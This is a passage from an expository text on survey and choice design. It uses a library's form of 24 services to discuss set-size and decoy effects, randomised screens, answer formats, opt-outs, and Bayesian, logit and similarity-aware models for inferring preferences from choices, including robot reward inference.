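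The number of similar options affects what people choose, as does their position in the range. *Adding similar choices can change which products look like the middle option* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes six studies with 9,377 people, which Marissa Sharif, Elizabeth Webb and Sudeep Bhatia reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. People were more likely to choose an option at the end of a range when several similar options sat at the same end. If the library offered two, four, nine, ten or eleven extra hours, eleven would seem less extreme than if it offered only two, four or eleven.

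An earlier version of the paper, *Seemingly More Extreme*, explains why this can lead people to choose more extreme options from longer lists. A longer list is more likely to have several options near each end, so people no longer see those options as unusual. The earlier version also found that the effect weakens when the list is made up differently. Residents who ask for eleven extra hours on a long form and four on a short one may therefore be avoiding whatever looks unusual on the form, rather than answering out of confusion or tiredness. Eleven hours looks less unusual when nine and ten are also listed.

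An unattractive option can make a set less appealing even if nobody compares it closely with the others. Stephanie Smith and Stephen Spiller studied decisions that people make in stages, such as choosing a restaurant and then a meal. In 15 studies, adding a less-preferred item to an attractive set made people less likely to choose that set, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *An extra option can make an attractive menu less appealing, experiments find*. The result applies to the sets they tested, so an extra dish won't necessarily drive customers away from a restaurant.

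This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that adding unattractive options makes people more satisfied and more likely to decide, but that finding concerns people already choosing from a list, who can quickly dismiss a poor option. People deciding whether to look at the list at all may judge it by its average quality, which a poor option lowers. If so, dropping a few services that hardly anyone would want could encourage more residents to start the form, although Smith and Spiller did not study questionnaires.

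In *Warnings did not consistently undo the influence of product lineups*, Nordqvist (2026) tested warnings that the line-up might steer people's choices. In two experiments with electric toothbrushes and wireless headphones, the warnings did not consistently remove the line-up's influence, though one warning did reduce one effect in a laboratory comparison. Rather than rely on warning residents, the staff will do better to vary which services they show together, so that no service always benefits from appearing beside the same alternatives.

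### Splitting 24 services across six screens

The library can show every resident all 24 services on six screens of four, or in six boxes of four on a paper form, and ask for one choice from each. A screen of four contains six pairs of services, so each resident sees 36 of the 276 possible pairs together. With 500 residents, each pair appears together about 65 times.

That figure overstates what the staff learn about each pair. When a resident ticks one service out of four, the staff learn that it beat the other three, but not how those three rank. On average, then, only about 33 of a pair's 65 appearances produce a direct result between the two services. The margin of error on 33 results is about 17 percentage points either way, which is too wide to settle a close contest. But an analyst can also compare two services by how each did against the same rivals. If Sunday opening usually beats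 tax help and tax help usually beats the recording booth, Sunday opening probably beats the booth.

The 500 residents give 3,000 ticks this way instead of 500. An average service gets about 125 ticks, compared with 21 if everyone ticks one box on a list of 24. Chance would typically move its total by about 8% instead of 21%. But every resident has to answer six questions, and some screens will show nothing they want. Unless the form lets them decline, they will have to choose something anyway, which will produce more non-attitudes like Dev's.

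Splitting the list also may not help each resident choose better. In *Menu Design Meets Market Design*, Caspari, Hild and colleagues (2026) found that people reversed about one choice in six when they could reconsider, and that breaking a large menu into a series of pairs did not help. The case for showing four options per screen therefore rests more on the extra ticks and varied line-ups than on reducing residents' mistakes.

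### How to randomise the groups

The simplest method is to have a computer shuffle the 24 services separately for each resident and show them four to a screen. Each service then has the same chance, 3 in 23 or about 13%, of sharing a screen with any other. Each is also equally likely to appear in any position on any of the six screens.

The staff should not give everyone the same six groups, even if the groups look sensible. Grouping by theme would put all the plans for longer hours on one screen and all the equipment on another. The staff would learn which plan for longer hours residents liked best, and which piece of equipment, but not whether they wanted longer hours more than equipment. With the same groups for everyone, 240 of the 276 possible pairs would never appear on the same screen. A weak service could also win its group just because the staff had placed it with three weaker ones.

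A paper questionnaire needs a limited number of printed versions. Researchers often use a balanced incomplete block design, which spreads the options evenly across versions of a survey. *Discrete choice experiments* (Reynolds, Popova and colleagues, 2025) describes how to divide the material into blocks, give people a block at random, and arrange the options in each block into sets for comparison. In each version of the library's form, a service appears in a set with three of the 23 others. Perfect balance therefore takes 23 versions, across which every pair of services appears together three times. The staff can print these and hand them out at random. Fewer versions would also work reasonably well, as long as every service appears with a good mix of others.

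If the 24 services include two versions of the same thing, such as Sunday opening for six hours and for two, shuffling will still put them on the same screen for about 13% of residents. The shorter version may then act as a decoy and make the longer one look better. The best solution is to choose one version before printing. If the staff need to test both, they can keep them off the same screen and compare how each does against other services, though this comparison will be less precise.

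### How many screens residents can manage

Six screens happens to match the number of questions that Chung and colleagues found best, but the evidence on fatigue is mixed. In the caribou protection survey that Swait and Adamowicz analysed, people first read a lot of unfamiliar material, and their answers became less consistent after three or four questions. In the orange juice survey, answers were still becoming more consistent at the end of 16 questions. People in that survey probably needed time to learn to compare cartons of juice in a table, but had little to read after that.

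Short names on the library's form should make six screens manageable. If a trial shows residents giving up halfway, the staff can show each person 12 randomly chosen services on three screens. With 500 residents, each pair of services would then share a screen about 33 times instead of 65, and some residents would never see their favourite. Random selection is still much fairer than a shortlist chosen by the staff, because every service loses about the same number of supporters.

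The library could instead keep the six screens and add a seventh showing the six services the resident has ticked. Suppose again that the resident has one favourite, one unit better than the rest, and that b is 2. The resident picks the favourite 71% of the time on its screen of four and then 60% of the time on the final screen of six, so it is the final choice 42% of the time, compared with 24% on a single list of 24. The gain comes from asking for more answers, and the calculation assumes that the resident is as careful on the last screen as on the first.

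A service shown with three weak rivals on its first screen is more likely to reach the final screen, so the staff should not count final ticks without considering each service's earlier rivals. They could avoid this problem by using the first six screens to rank services for the town and the last only to find out what each resident likes most.

To check whether four is the right number, the staff can give half the residents six screens of four services and the other half four screens of six, so that everyone sees all 24. The longer screens yield slightly more information from fewer questions, with 20 direct results per resident instead of 18. If Sunday opening is a unit ahead of every other service and b stays at 2, residents should pick it on 71% of its screens of four and 60% of its screens of six. If its share on the longer screens is near 60%, the staff could use them and ask each resident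 two fewer questions. If the share is near 35%, the longer screens have made answers much more random, and screens of four are worth the extra questions.

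## Choosing the form of the answer

The staff still have to decide how residents should respond to the four services on each screen. A resident could tick a favourite, mark the best and the worst, rank all four, score each one, or compare them two at a time. The form can change the result, as it did for the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The staff must also decide what to offer residents who would rather not choose.

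### Ticks, rankings and scores

The forms differ in how many of a screen's six pairs an answer settles and in how quickly the work grows with the list.

| Form | Pairs settled with 4 services | Answers needed with 4 services | Answers needed with 24 services | How failure shows in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one | 3 | 1 | 1 | Services near the top win too often |
| Best and worst | 5 | 2 | 2 | Both ticks keep landing in the same positions |
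| Rank all | 6 | 4 | 24 | Rankings copy the printed order |
| Rate each | Up to 6 | 4 | 24 | Everything gets the same score |
| Every pair | 6 | 6 | 276 | Answers go round in a circle |
| Knockout of pairs | 4 | 3 | 23 | The winner changes with the pairings |

Marking the worst service as well as the best takes one more tick per screen and hardly any more reading. With 500 residents and six screens of four services each, it raises the number of direct comparisons for each pair of services from about 33 to 54. The extra comparisons all involve the least-liked service on a screen, so they help the staff rank all 24 services but do little to identify the one the library should add.

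An analyst can treat a ranking as a series of picks. Under the logit choice rule, the chance that a resident ranks four services in the order A, B, C, D is

P(A from A, B, C, D) × P(B from B, C, D) × P(C from C, D)

This assumes that people choose their third place as carefully as their first. A resident who cares only about Sunday opening may rank the other options in the order the form lists them, so the staff should check the lower rankings for order effects before relying on them.

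Ranking also gets harder as each option takes longer to read, so four short service names are much easier to rank than four detailed descriptions. In *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, Frey, Leigh and colleagues (2025) asked app developers and health organisations which quality checks for health apps they would pay for. Each check had five or six features, such as its price and how long it took. The researchers decided that ranking several checks, or even choosing among more than two, would be too demanding.

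Only scores can show that a resident likes all four services, or none of them. The typical problem with scores is straight-lining, where someone gives everything the same score to get through the form. But a row of sevens can also come from someone who really does like everything. A question with an obvious answer can help catch careless responses. Frey and colleagues included a pair in which one check was better in every respect, and 3 of 41 developers and 5 of 46 health-system representatives chose the worse one. The researchers kept these people in the main analysis because removing everyone who seems irrational can bias the results.

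Ratings can also make a clear favourite look only narrowly preferred. In *Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2024), Evangelidis found that a larger share of people favoured the better of two options when choosing between them than when rating them. Choices were typically more sensitive to the difference between the options, and ratings were sometimes noisier.

Ticks have the opposite drawback, because people read too much into a large majority. Evangelidis and two colleagues found in 2025 that people who hear that 90% prefer A to B assume A is much better liked. More often, A is only slightly better liked on average. If 90% of residents tick Sunday opening over late opening on weekdays, the staff know that residents agree, but not whether they care very much.

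### Comparing two at a time

Questions that ask people to choose between two options are easy to answer and make contradictions visible. Comparing every pair of four services takes six questions, which can be answered in 64 ways. Only 24 of these fit a ranking. The other 40 contain a circle, such as preferring Sunday opening to tax help, tax help to the recording booth, and the booth to Sunday opening. Someone who guesses every answer will contradict themselves 63% of the time.

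Someone whose answers form a circle may be guessing between services they know nothing about, but they may also know all the services well and like them equally. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people the same 15 choices between lotteries five times. For about a quarter of them, all 75 answers fitted one stable ranking with ties allowed, and about half of these people had at least one tie. The researchers limited which answers could count as ties. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that without such limits, an analyst could explain away every contradiction as indifference.

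Asking about every pair becomes impractical with a long list, so a designer might use a knockout instead. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues that shoppers would choose better if websites showed them two products, then the winner against a third, and so on. The paper is purely theoretical, and Das gives the lack of suitable data as its limitation.

In Das's example, a shopper likes coffee best, then juice, then tea. Das assumes that the shopper overlooks coffee 40% of the time when all three are on show, but only 10% of the time in a pair. The shopper then chooses coffee 60% of the time from the full display, and 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) when coffee has to win two pairs. The advantage of pairs comes entirely from the assumed figures. If the shopper notices each drink with the same probability p in either format, they notice every drink shown with probability p³ in the full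 display and p⁴ across the two pairs, so the full display does better. If the probability of noticing each drink is 70% with three on show, it has to rise to about 77% with two before pairs do better.

Das had the proofs checked by computer, so the open question is whether people attend that much better to pairs. In an experiment by Caspari and colleagues, breaking a large menu into pairs did not help, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

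The order of the pairs matters too. Suppose again that Sunday opening is one unit ahead of the other 23 services and b is 2, so it wins 88% of its pairs. In Das's procedure, if it appears in the first pair, it has to win 23 times in a row, which happens 5% of the time. If it appears last, it has to win only once. Averaged over random orders, it is the final winner 29% of the time, compared with 24% when residents tick one box on the full list.

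A knockout tournament also takes 23 questions, but Sunday opening needs only four or five wins, so it succeeds 55% of the time. With the six screens of four and a final screen of six, it succeeds 42% of the time, but residents answer only seven questions. The shorter format seems better for a library form because it requires less patience from residents.

### What a refusal means

On any of these forms, some residents will leave questions blank because nothing appeals to them, they can't decide between services, or the form is too much work.

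The idea that people refuse because they are torn comes largely from Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*. They argued that people put off a decision more often when attractive options have different advantages. In one of their studies, people looking for an apartment were more likely to wait if they saw two that differed in rent and distance from campus than if they saw only one.

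*Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) tested what kind of added option has this effect. Dhar asked 190 students to imagine buying products such as speakers and laptops, and let them decline. Adding a second, equally attractive product raised the share who declined by an average of 11 percentage points, while adding a clearly inferior one lowered it by 14 points. It made no significant difference whether the two attractive products differed in two features or four, so Dhar concluded that people were put off by how close the products were overall, not by the number of trade-offs.

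He then had 30 students think aloud. Students who declined to choose between two equally attractive products had made about as many favourable comments about one as about the other (2.6 and 2.4 on average). Those who chose had made 2.6 favourable comments about their choice and 1.4 about the alternative. In another experiment, students who first rated every feature of both products declined 17 percentage points more often, apparently because rating the features made the products seem more alike. A library that asks residents to score the cost, hours and location of each service before choosing could get more blank answers for the same reason.

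This evidence now looks much weaker. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) went back over the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 people in total. Their results cast doubt on whether the effects can be repeated. Some people may still decline because they are torn, but experimenters can't reliably make them do so by putting two good options side by side. So the staff have no good reason to assume that someone who left the answer blank liked several services.

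In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people choosing between lotteries could avoid the choice at a small expected cost. They rarely did, and when they did, it was mostly because no lottery was plainly better or the lotteries were complicated. Every lottery paid money, so people probably weren't declining because nothing appealed to them. But the experiment doesn't show whether they were torn between the lotteries or wanted to avoid the work of comparing them.

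Effort alone can be enough to stop people from choosing. In Kuksov and Villas-Boas's model, from *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice*, people give up when finding a good fit would take too many evaluations. Sudeep Bhatia described an even simpler model to Medical Xpress (2016), in which people defer a decision if they haven't made it by a certain time.

### Telling the reasons apart

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, turned several reasons for declining into formulas. They asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and let some of them answer that they would flip a coin. If people decline because the options are too close, the chance that they decline is

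exp(L) / (exp(L) + exp(d) + exp(−d))

Here d is the difference in utility between the two options, and L measures how readily the person declines. If people decline because neither option is good enough, the chance is

exp(L) / (exp(L) + exp(u_1) + exp(u_2))

where u_1 and u_2 are the utilities of the two options.

Suppose a resident gives two services a utility of 0 each, and L is 1. Both formulas predict that the resident declines to choose 58% of the time. If the library improves both services by one unit, the "not good enough" formula predicts 33%, while the "too close" formula still predicts 58% because the gap between the services hasn't changed. So if improving both services doesn't reduce the number of blanks, poor services are probably not the reason residents leave the question blank.

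McElfresh and colleagues fitted these and other rules to the answers of 106 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients and chosen the coin at least once. "Too close" best described 29 people, and "not good enough" best described 8. Another 22 seemed to decline when both patients had strong claims. A general-purpose neural network did best for 30 people, but it doesn't explain why they declined. The researchers fitted the rules to only 20 answers from each person, so these groups are rough, but no single reason covered everyone.

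### "About equal" and "don't know"

Dhar distinguishes indifference, in which a person doesn't care which option they get, from indecision, in which they aren't ready to commit. A resident like Ben, who only slightly prefers the recording booth, might tick "about equal", but Dev, who has no opinion, needs a "don't know" box. If one box covered both answers, nobody reading the results could tell residents who judged the options about equal from those who had no opinion.

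If a question has no "about equal" option, a tiny difference between the choices can look like a strong consensus. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to.

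Analysts often count a declined choice as half a vote for each side, which can change the winner. In an example from the same paper, 16 people who must choose prefer X to Y by 10 votes to 6. When they can decline, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people decline. Splitting the 7 declined votes equally makes Y the winner, 8.5 to 7.5.

The researchers tested this practice on 15 pairs of patients, with 60 people who had to choose and 62 who could flip a coin instead. When people had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the votes on average. When people could flip a coin, the figure was 89% if the researchers ignored the flips and 77% if they split them equally. To match the 83%, about 71% of the flips would have to count for the more popular patient, so many people who chose to flip probably had a leaning they didn't want to act on.

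The survey researcher Jon Krosnick has argued that offering answers like "don't know" encourages people to avoid effort. In his view, many respondents are satisficers, who settle for any answer that gets them past the question. Carla, who had never thought about the services, could have worked out a preference in half a minute, but she might not bother if the survey offered a "don't know" box.

The argument against requiring an answer is that people will produce non-attitudes, as Dev did. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments with real goods that people who could pay a small cost to put off a choice generally chose more consistently than people who had to choose. Part of the improvement may come from people putting off the hardest choices, which leaves only easier ones to analyse. Forced answers can also create an opinion that most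 people don't hold. Evangelidis and a colleague found that once "equally" was an available or obvious answer, most people stopped saying that others feel more strongly about the results of acting than of not acting.

Krosnick's worry applies to people like Carla and the opposing worry to people like Dev, so both can be right in the same survey. In the experiments by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people could decline to choose at a small cost, which suggests a compromise. The library could follow "don't know" or "about equal" with one more short question, so that neither answer lets people finish sooner.

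An opt-out might also change which service wins. According to *Rejectable Choice Sets*, an opt-out leads people to ask whether each option meets their minimum needs, as well as which is best. A resident who works all day might then pay more attention to whether a service is open in the evening. Evangelidis found no systematic loss for particular options in nine replications, although earlier research had suggested that opt-outs take votes mainly from middling or compromise options.

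### Asking which, then whether

Frey and colleagues used a method called dual response, in which people choose between the options before they can decline. Each participant saw two quality checks and picked the one they would recommend to their organisation. They then said whether they would recommend that check or no check at all. The researchers chose this design because people may use an ordinary opt-out to save effort or avoid a difficult choice. With dual response, people have already compared the options when they get the chance to decline, so declining spares them almost no effort or difficulty.

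The method also records which check people prefer even if they would rather have neither, which an ordinary opt-out does not. If someone picked check A and then stayed with it, the researchers counted one choice, of A from a set containing A, B and no check. If the person picked A and then preferred no check, the researchers counted two choices, A over B and no check over both.

The answers to the question about declining let the researchers estimate demand. They predicted that 89% of developers would use a check with the best value of every feature, 49% would use one with middling values, and 12% would use one with the worst. If they had only asked developers to choose between two checks, they could not have estimated that about half would turn down the middling one. But with only 41 developers, the 49% could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 63%.

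Dual response is less useful when almost everyone wants one of the options. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, Kumar, Tele and colleagues (2023) had participants choose between two treatment plans and an ordinary opt-out. The 153 participants strongly preferred treatment to opting out, so asking about the opt-out separately would probably have added little.

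The library could ask, "Which of these four services would you most like?" and then, "Should the library add it, or spend the money on the services it already has?" A resident torn between two good services can pick either and still say the library should add it. Choosing the existing services then mostly means that none of the four appealed enough. Dev still has to tick something first, so this form needs a "no view" box as well.

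Asking the questions in the opposite order would be closer to how many people shop. Dhar and Nowlis (2004) point out in *To buy or not to buy* that shoppers may decide whether to buy before they decide what to buy. But a resident who says at the start that they want nothing new will reveal nothing about the four services.

### Dividing up 100 blank answers

Suppose the library has already sent out the long form, which asks, "Which one of these 24 services would you most like?" Of 500 residents who return it, 400 tick a service and 100 leave the question blank. If the staff treat every blank as a rejection, they will conclude that 20% of residents want nothing new.

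A second version of the form adds one question: "If you did not tick a service, what was the main reason?" The 100 blanks might then divide like this:

| Main reason | Residents | How the staff can use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the services appeals to me | 30 | Count it as a preference for no new service |
| I like two or more about equally | 25 | Ask which ones |
| There was too much to read | 20 | Send a form with fewer services |
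| I have no view | 10 | Leave it out when comparing services |
| No answer | 15 | Treat the reason as unknown |

The share of residents who want nothing new is now 6%, or 9% if all 15 who skipped the follow-up question felt the same way.

The follow-up can also show that a result is closer than it looked. Suppose Sunday opening got 70 ticks and tool lending got 62. Of the 25 residents who liked several services equally, 18 named tool lending among their favourites and 6 named Sunday opening. Adding these to the ticks would put tool lending ahead by 80 to 76, but it would be unfair because the residents who ticked one service had no chance to name others they liked as much. Staff should treat the result as undecided and ask a new sample of residents to choose between the two.

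The reasons people give may be wrong, and someone in a hurry may tick whichever comes first, so the staff should vary the order of the reasons too. They can test one reason directly by sending a form with four services to the 20 residents who said the list was too long. If most of them still leave it blank, the length of the list was probably not the main problem.

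## Inferring preferences from the choices people make

With the blank forms sorted out, the staff still have 400 ticks to interpret. Each tick records a resident's choice, but the staff want to know how much residents value each service. Value-learning systems infer values from choices using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a belief.

### From a tick to an estimate

Jeon and colleagues describe the steps in terms general enough to fit almost any behaviour. The analyst lists the options the person could have chosen and works out what would happen under each. The logit choice rule then gives the probability of the actual choice under each guess about the person's utilities, and Bayes' rule updates the guesses:

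P(u given i) = P(i from C, given u) × P(u) / Z

Here u is one guess about the person's utilities, P(u) is the probability the analyst gave that guess before seeing the choice, i is the option the person chose from the set C, and Z is the number that makes the updated probabilities add up to 1.

Jeon and colleagues' framework covers choices that nobody presented as choices. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue, so its designers can treat this as evidence that the person disliked what it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that the analyst may get the set of options wrong when nobody has written it down. Although the library's form prints every option, it doesn't record which services the resident weighed, and the inference depends on those.

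Suppose a resident ticks service A on the form with 24 services, and b is 1. The analyst compares two guesses. In the first, A is two units better than each of the other 23, which are equally good, so the chance of this tick is 7.4 / (7.4 + 23), or 24%. In the second, all 24 are equally good, so the chance is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. The tick is 5.8 times as likely under the first guess, so an analyst who began with even odds now has odds of 5.8 to 1, or 85%, that A is the favourite.

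### Options nobody weighed

Now suppose the resident happened to notice only A and one other service. The chance of noticing A is the same whether or not A is better, so it cancels out. The chance of picking A from the two is 88% if A is better and 50% if it isn't, so the odds that A is better should rise by a factor of only 1.8.

| Services the resident weighed | Shift in the odds that A is better | Probability, starting from even odds |
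|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |
| 6 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| 24 | 5.8 to 1 | 85% |

The error grows with each answer. If five residents with the same tastes all tick A, an analyst who assumes they considered every service will put the odds at about 6,800 to 1. If each resident noticed only two services, the correct odds are 17 to 1.

Services that residents overlook are also underrated. Each tick for A lowers the odds that tax help is the favourite, because a resident who liked tax help best would probably have ticked it. Those odds should fall by 21% if the resident weighed all 24 services, but by only about 3% if the resident noticed just A and one other, since the other was probably not tax help.

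All this assumes that residents notice services by chance. But Ana, who has wanted a recording booth for years, will find it wherever it appears on the page. If people are twice as likely to notice a service they love, a tick from a resident who considered two services should shift the odds by a factor of 3.5 instead of 1.8.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this kind of error with a grocery store that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and flashy, and the other is cheap and dull but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

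A robot that infers preferences from a person's choices can be wrong about which options the person considered. "Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts these errors by whether the person considered the best option, and by how the robot's assumed options compare with the ones the person considered. It leaves out cases where the person picks something the robot thought impossible, because the robot can then tell that its assumption is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

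To compare the classes, they simulated a person showing a robot how to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava on some squares. Reaching the goal in the far corner was worth 2 points. The person demonstrated the best route from a random set of routes, and the robot had to infer from it how much the person minded lava and each extra step. The robot did this once assuming the right set of routes and once assuming a wrong one, then planned its own route from each inference. Regret is the number of points it lost by assuming the wrong set.

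| Class | Did the person weigh the best option? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of those the person weighed | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All those the person weighed, and more | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of those the person weighed, and some others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All those the person weighed, and more | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Some of those the person weighed, and some others | 2.06 |

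The peanut example belongs to B2. There is no B1, because if the person weighed every option the robot assumes they had, those options cannot include a best option that the person missed.

In A2, assuming the wrong set helped slightly. This makes sense if the person happened to consider the best option, because they would have chosen it from the larger set too. The robot then correctly infers that this option beats the extra ones, even though the person never looked at them. Freedman and colleagues prove that the results for A1 and A2 must mirror each other. If the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets, swapping the set they considered with the set the robot assumes turns every loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely, though a single mistake can still cause a large loss.

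B3 is dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes. In one simulation, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth. The largest loss in this class was 24.7 points, compared with 1.6 in B2.

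The library could make this mistake through a clerical error. Suppose a resident gets a screen with the recording booth and three services they like even less, and ticks the booth. If someone files the answer under a version of the form that listed the booth with the resident's three favourites, the analysis will count the booth as preferred to all three favourites. A library that prints 23 versions of its form therefore needs to record which version each resident got.

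These are simulations, and each class had only 24 trials. The median regret was zero in every class, so a few very bad cases produced the high average in B3. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the choice sets at random. When they used a more realistic set, limited to routes that ended at the goal, the robot lost 0.67 points. The person had overlooked a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal.

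Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume a large choice set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. For the library, that would mean assuming residents weighed all 24 services. This is safer than guessing at the wrong handful, but it isn't harmless, because every resident who missed their favourite becomes a case of B2. The staff also can't assume they know the direction of the error. Assuming too many options makes the analyst too sure in the library example, but in the grids it usually left the robot less sure than it should have been, perhaps because the routes shared features and an extra route could fit several explanations.

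Showing four services at a time limits the error. If a resident weighs only two of the four, the analyst will shift the odds by 2.8 to 1 instead of the correct 1.8 to 1, a much smaller error than shifting them by 5.8 to 1.

### When answers become more random

A resident who weighs every service may still choose less consistently from a long list. Suppose Sunday opening is one unit better than tax help, and b, which measures consistency, is 2 on the short form but 1 on the long one. On the long form, Sunday opening then gets about 2.7 ticks for every one that tax help gets. To estimate the gap between the two services, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of these odds, which is about 1, and divides it by b. The correct b gives a gap of one unit, but an analyst who still uses the short form's b gets half a unit.

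Halving every gap doesn't change the ranking, but the mistake matters when the staff combine groups. If parents filled in the long form and students the short one, adding up the estimated utilities would give students' wishes twice the weight of parents'.

Collecting more long forms will not reveal the error. The logit rule uses only the product of b and the gap, so a gap of one unit with b at 1 predicts the same choices from every set as a gap of half a unit with b at 2. To separate the two, the staff need the earlier comparison between short and long forms handed out at random. If the odds fall from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1 in that comparison, b has halved.

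The staff can check this explanation against other pairs. If only b has changed, the logarithm of the odds should halve for every pair. For example, if people choose one service over another 73% of the time on the short form, they should choose it 62% of the time on the long one. If they still choose it 73% of the time, something other than b has changed.

This gives only the ratio between the two values of b, but the ratio is enough. The staff can set b to 2 on the short form, which fixes the unit of utility, and use 1 on the long form. Jeon and colleagues likewise give each kind of feedback its own b when they combine several kinds, then multiply the resulting probabilities. With b at 1, a tick on the long form multiplies the odds that Sunday opening is one unit ahead of everything else by 2.5. Keeping b at 2 would multiply them by 5.8.

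A resident who overlooks most of the list can look just like one who answers carelessly. Suppose b is 2, but each resident notices only two of the 24 services at random. Sunday opening will then get only 1.8 ticks for every tick that tax help gets, since most people who tick tax help didn't notice Sunday opening. An analyst who assumed that everyone read the whole list would conclude that b had fallen to 0.6.

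Checking randomly ordered forms for order effects can help tell these explanations apart, because position should matter little if residents read everything and then choose carelessly.

### Differences that are hard to see

People can also pay close attention to some comparisons and little to others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Choices split nearly 50–50 in both cases, so the usual analysis treats both as near-indifference.

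In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another is

n + b·d

where d is how much better the option would seem after careful thought, b is how much attention this comparison gets, and n is any default tendency, such as picking whatever comes first. If b is the same for every comparison and n is zero, limited attention only shrinks the estimates. If b varies, the ranking itself can come out wrong.

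Suppose tax help is worth 2 units to residents, Sunday opening 1 and the recording booth 0, but the form explains tax help badly. With figures based on an example of Xing's, 100 residents compare each pair:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| Tax help or Sunday opening | 60 to 40 |
| Tax help or recording booth | 60 to 40 |
| Sunday opening or recording booth | 88 to 12 |

Tax help wins both of its contests. But when every pair gets the same number of votes, the two-option logit model ranks services by their total votes, and Sunday opening has 128 to tax help's 120. So the model ranks Sunday opening first, even though most residents preferred tax help. More votes would not fix this, because the shares would stay the same.

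Xing shows that when people can barely see a difference between two options, halving the attention they give it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better. The library would therefore do better to explain tax help properly than to send out four times as many forms. The explanation would also be a rough test of what the close vote meant. If support for tax help jumps when residents learn what it includes, the difference was probably hidden from them.

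Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. Uneven attention can make the results circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no single score for each chatbot fits all the votes. Across 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, this circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a figure as high as 4.2% less than once in 100 tries. But the votes came from many people asking many different things, and pooling them can create circular results even if every voter is attentive. Xing therefore says that the result fits the theory but does not establish that attention is the cause.

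### Near-duplicates

The logit rule can mispredict choices between similar options, however carefully people choose. Suppose a resident likes Sunday opening and the recording booth equally, so the rule gives each a 50% chance. If the library lists three versions of Sunday opening with slightly different hours, the rule gives each of the four options 25%, and the booth's predicted chance falls by half. Most people would probably still decide between Sundays and the booth first, which would keep the booth's chance near 50%.

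Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with routes around an obstacle on a screen. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The logit rule predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. Only 37 people saw the extra routes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 57%, but even the low end is slightly above the predicted 23%.

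Their alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each option by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(i from C) is proportional to exp(b·u_i) / (sum over j in C of s(i, j))

The similarity s(i, j) is 1 when two options are identical and near 0 when they have little in common. The sum includes the option itself, so a unique option keeps its full weight. If the three versions of Sunday opening are practically identical, each keeps a third of its weight and the booth's share returns to 50%. If their similarity is 0.5, each keeps half and the booth's share is 40%.

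Duplicates distort inference as well as prediction. When a resident ticks the booth on this list of four, an ordinary logit analysis treats the booth as having beaten three rivals and shifts the odds that it is the favourite by 2.8 to 1. If the three Sundays are one rival, the shift should be 1.8 to 1. Bobu and colleagues found that, with the logit rule, an observer infers too much from choices that have few close neighbours and too little from choices that have many.

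The logit rule sometimes works better than LESS. In simulations where people followed the logit rule, the logit analysis recovered their preferences more accurately. Bobu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Interpreting a route requires a sample of the routes the person could have taken. When the researchers used one person's demonstration at a time, LESS generally gave steadier answers if that sample was small, but the logit rule was steadier when they pooled all 12 people. LESS also requires someone to decide what counts as similar. Two services might look alike because both cost little, or because both help the same people.

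### Letting utility depend on the other options

Decoys and compromises call for a more flexible model, because they change how attractive an option looks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, keep the logit formula but let each option's utility depend on the set it appears in:

u_i(C) = v_i + (sum over j of v_i(j)) + (sum over pairs j, k of v_i(j, k)) + ...

The term v_i is option i's own utility, v_i(j) is how much the presence of option j adds to or subtracts from it, and v_i(j, k) is the extra effect of j and k together. For example, v_i(j) is positive when j is a poor version of Sunday opening that makes the good version, i, look better, and negative when j is a close substitute for i. The term v_i(j, k) is positive when i is a middling plan that gains from having more extreme plans, j and k, on either side. A neural network estimates these terms, and the analyst decides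 how many options may interact at once.

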